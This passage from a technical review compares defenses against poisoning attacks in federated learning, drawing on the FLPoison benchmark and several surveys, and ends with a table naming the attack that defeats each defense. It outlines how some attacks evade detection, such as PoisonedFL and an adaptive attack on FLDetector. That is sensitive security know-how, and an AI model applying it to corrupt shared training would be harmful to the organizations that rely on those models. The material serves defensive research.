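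The table shows mean results for plain averaging and six of the defenses. The accuracy columns cover the eight untargeted attacks, and the attack success columns cover the other seven. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10 across all the rules.

| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
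| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

The accuracy columns apparently include one run without an attack as well as the eight with one, because they match the paper's averages for each attack only if that run is counted. Accuracy in the eight attacked runs alone was therefore lower than the columns show, by about four points for plain averaging on MNIST.

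FLTrust had the highest accuracy on both datasets. The server's clean examples came from the same distribution as the clients' data, an advantage that a real operator may lack.

The defenses differed greatly in computing time. With a small MNIST model, most of the rules based on medians or distances took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. Divide-and-Conquer took 735 times as long and FoolsGold 1,634 times.

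### Crude attacks and misleading averages

On CIFAR-10, random noise did the most damage, lowering average accuracy across the rules to 50.3%. The attack by Fang and colleagues lowered it to 50.5%, and reversed updates lowered it to 54.2%. More refined attacks did less damage, with accuracy staying near 66% under inner product manipulation, Min-Max and Min-Sum, and at 70.1% under *A Little Is Enough*. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 70.1% to the small shift that the attack's formula allows. With four attackers among 20 clients, for example, the formula gives a shift of 0.16 standard deviations, whereas Baruch and colleagues had used 1.

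These averages give every defense equal weight, including those that hardly resist noise. If noise reduced six of 17 defenses to guessing, at 10% accuracy, and left the other 11 at 72%, the average would be about 50%, close to the measured figure. A refined attack that lowered every defense's accuracy by six points would look much weaker on average, but it would be a greater threat to an operator using one of those 11.

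Averaging over different kinds of data can also hide differences between attacks. With FedSGD and similar client data, accuracy was 51.5% under reversed updates and 87.9% under Min-Sum. With uneven data, it was 42.3% and 26.0%, respectively. Yet the two attacks look equally strong when averaged across the four MNIST settings, with accuracies of 57.9% under reversed updates and 57.3% under Min-Sum. Min-Sum's distance limit allows much larger malicious changes when honest clients' updates differ more from each other.

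Uneven data also hurt some defenses more than others. On MNIST, Divide-and-Conquer averaged about 96% with similar data and 70% with uneven data, while FLTrust fell only from 94% to 90%.

Krum did worse than plain averaging in all four MNIST settings, probably because it applies a single client's update without averaging it with others. Plain averaging is still unsafe because a huge malicious update would defeat it, but none of the eight untargeted attacks deliberately sends one. Krum was also among the best defenses against backdoors on CIFAR-10, though it often greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. With FedSGD and uneven data, accuracy on clean images during these attacks averaged 44.6% under Krum and 75.8% under the geometric median.

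Zhang and colleagues also tested the defenses on MNIST with 50 clients, raising the malicious share from 10% to 48%. Accuracy under the strongest untargeted attacks fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and Divide-and-Conquer.

All clients took part in every round, so the benchmark resembles a group of organizations more than a population of phones. Attackers could act in every round, and defenses that rely on a client's history had a complete record. Selecting clients at random would make both the attacks and these defenses somewhat less effective. Chen and colleagues likewise concluded from their backdoor tests that testing under idealized conditions often overstates the risk.

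### How 50 papers tested their defenses

Khan and colleagues found that about half of the 50 papers gave all clients similar data and about 40% used simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels. Only 4% measured accuracy for individual clients. Khan and colleagues state in their abstract that around 30% tested on MNIST alone, but their list includes only six such papers, or 12%. About 35 of the 50 used MNIST in some way, so the 30% may be MNIST's share of all dataset choices.

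Tests on MNIST make defenses look better than they are. With federated averaging and 20% of clients malicious, the attack by Fang and colleagues reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy by up to 50% on CIFAR-10, but by no more than about two percentage points on MNIST. As in Baruch and colleagues' tests, attackers found it harder to hide malicious updates on MNIST, the easier task.

An attack's measured effect also depends on how researchers make the clients' data uneven. One common method divides clients into groups and gives each group extra examples of one class, so clients in the same group still hold similar data. With this method, the attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 84% to 75% at the most uneven setting. When Khan and colleagues instead drew a separate mixture of classes for each client, accuracy fell from 86% to 59%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's stronger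 attack lowered it to 51%.

FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates depart from their own past behavior, identified every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without flagging an honest client. On FEMNIST, where clients' data differ more, it missed every attacker.

Khan and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack on FLDetector. Each malicious client calculates the update the server will predict for it and adds a harmful vector about as long as the server's usual prediction error. On MNIST with federated averaging, FLDetector missed all the attackers, whether they made up 5% or 20% of the clients. With FedSGD and 20% malicious clients, it again missed them all and wrongly flagged 45% of the honest clients.

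The third defense they tested, FedRecover, repairs a model after the server has removed the attackers. It asks the remaining clients for new updates in some rounds and estimates the rest from stored ones. In one test, it reached about 76% accuracy with 40 rounds' worth of new updates, while retraining from scratch for 40 rounds reached about 80%.

Overall accuracy can hide damage to smaller classes. Khan and colleagues made one class of CIFAR-10 ten times as common as the others and attacked the trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 48%, but the average of the ten classes' accuracies was only 27%.

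Comparing results with an attack-free run can also mislead. In Malkani's study, accuracy with median aggregation fell by about 19 points when the largest heart hospital attacked, but the entire drop came from losing that hospital's honest data.

Papers on attacks also have gaps. Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of coordinated backdoors, and twelve did not report how long the backdoor lasted after the attackers stopped. The choice of datasets remains narrow. For example, *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, from September 2026, uses only MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

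### Why federated averaging is harder to poison than FedSGD

About 40% of the surveyed papers used FedSGD, in which each client takes one training step per round. In the MNIST tests by Khan and colleagues, FedSGD ran for 2,000 rounds, and the attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy from 92% to 80%. Federated averaging needed only 50 rounds, and accuracy fell from 98% to 96%. Khan and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to faster convergence, which gives the attacker fewer rounds to do harm.

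Local training also makes honest updates less noisy. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) points out that an update computed over several steps behaves roughly like an average of several gradients. Suppose each step has a useful part of length 1 and random noise of length 3. After 25 similar steps, the useful parts add up to 25, but the noise grows only to about 15 because it partly cancels. An attack small enough to hide in the noise can outweigh the useful part of a one-step update, but not that of a 25-step update. The benefit is smaller when clients' data differ, because those differences don't cancel in the same way.

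Khan and colleagues' comparison was not quite even, because they tuned federated averaging for accuracy but matched FedSGD to earlier papers. But FLPoison supports the result for untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, average accuracy under Fang and colleagues' attack was 29.1% with FedSGD and 54.8% with federated averaging. Backdoors often showed the opposite pattern, because local training gives the attacker time to train the backdoor without harming ordinary accuracy. On MNIST with similar data, Neurotoxin's success rate was 15.2% with FedSGD and 74.6% with federated averaging.

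Honest clients' training settings also affect backdoors. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, reviewed 15 papers and found that researchers varied the attackers' settings widely but often chose the honest clients' settings without a clear reason. In the published tests of A3FL, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. At a low learning rate, honest clients' updates do little to overwrite a backdoor. When Lachnit and Karame kept the rate constant at 0.02, the backdoor's success after the attack fell by about 42% and its lifespan by up to 79%.

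That change also lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 9.7%. With better-chosen settings, Lachnit and Karame shortened A3FL's lifespan by up to 98.6% with a loss of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy, without any other defense. A server can recommend such settings to honest clients whatever the attackers do. Some of A3FL's reported durability therefore came from how the honest clients trained. *BackFed* tries to remove such differences by testing backdoors under standard conditions, on both images and text.

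### What each defense needs and what defeats it

Another possible reason for FLTrust's lead in FLPoison is that none of the benchmark's attacks targets it. The results differ for PoisonedFL, an attack the benchmark doesn't include. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) tested PoisonedFL with 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, and the server picked a tenth of all clients in each round.

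Xie, Fang and Gong tested an attack that pushes each parameter up or down, in a direction chosen at random and kept throughout training. If the global model stops moving in the chosen directions, the server is probably rejecting the malicious updates, so the attacker makes them smaller. The tests covered five datasets, with plain averaging and eight defenses, including FLTrust, FLAME, FLDetector and FLCert. The error rate rose by at least 15.8 percentage points in all 45 combinations, and in 29 of them the final model was about as accurate as random guessing or worse.

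The table lists the main defenses that use a central server. The last column names an attack or situation that caused serious damage in published tests, though sometimes only with particular data or enough attackers.

| Defense | What the server must know | What it must see | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | A suitable length limit | Each update's length, or a proof of it | Edge-case backdoor |
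| Median | Nothing further | Every update | Min-Sum |
| Trimmed mean | The number of attackers | Every update | Attack tailored to the rule |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | The number of attackers | Every update | Attack tailored to the rule |
| Bulyan | The number of attackers | Every update | Min-Sum |
| Geometric median (RFA) | Nothing further | Weighted sums of updates | Edge-case backdoor |
| Centered clipping | A suitable clipping radius | Every update | A dominant client, if data size sets the weights |
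| Divide-and-Conquer | The approximate number of attackers | Every update | Min-Sum with uneven data |
| FLTrust | Clean, representative examples | Every update | PoisonedFL |
| FoolsGold | Nothing further | Each client's past updates | A lone attacker |
| FLAME | Nothing further | Every client's model | PoisonedFL |
| FLDetector | Nothing further | Each client's past updates | Harmful vector added to the expected update |
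| CRFL | A suitable noise level | The global model | A3FL with enough attackers |
| FLCert | A limit on attackers, to set the number of groups | One model per group | PoisonedFL |
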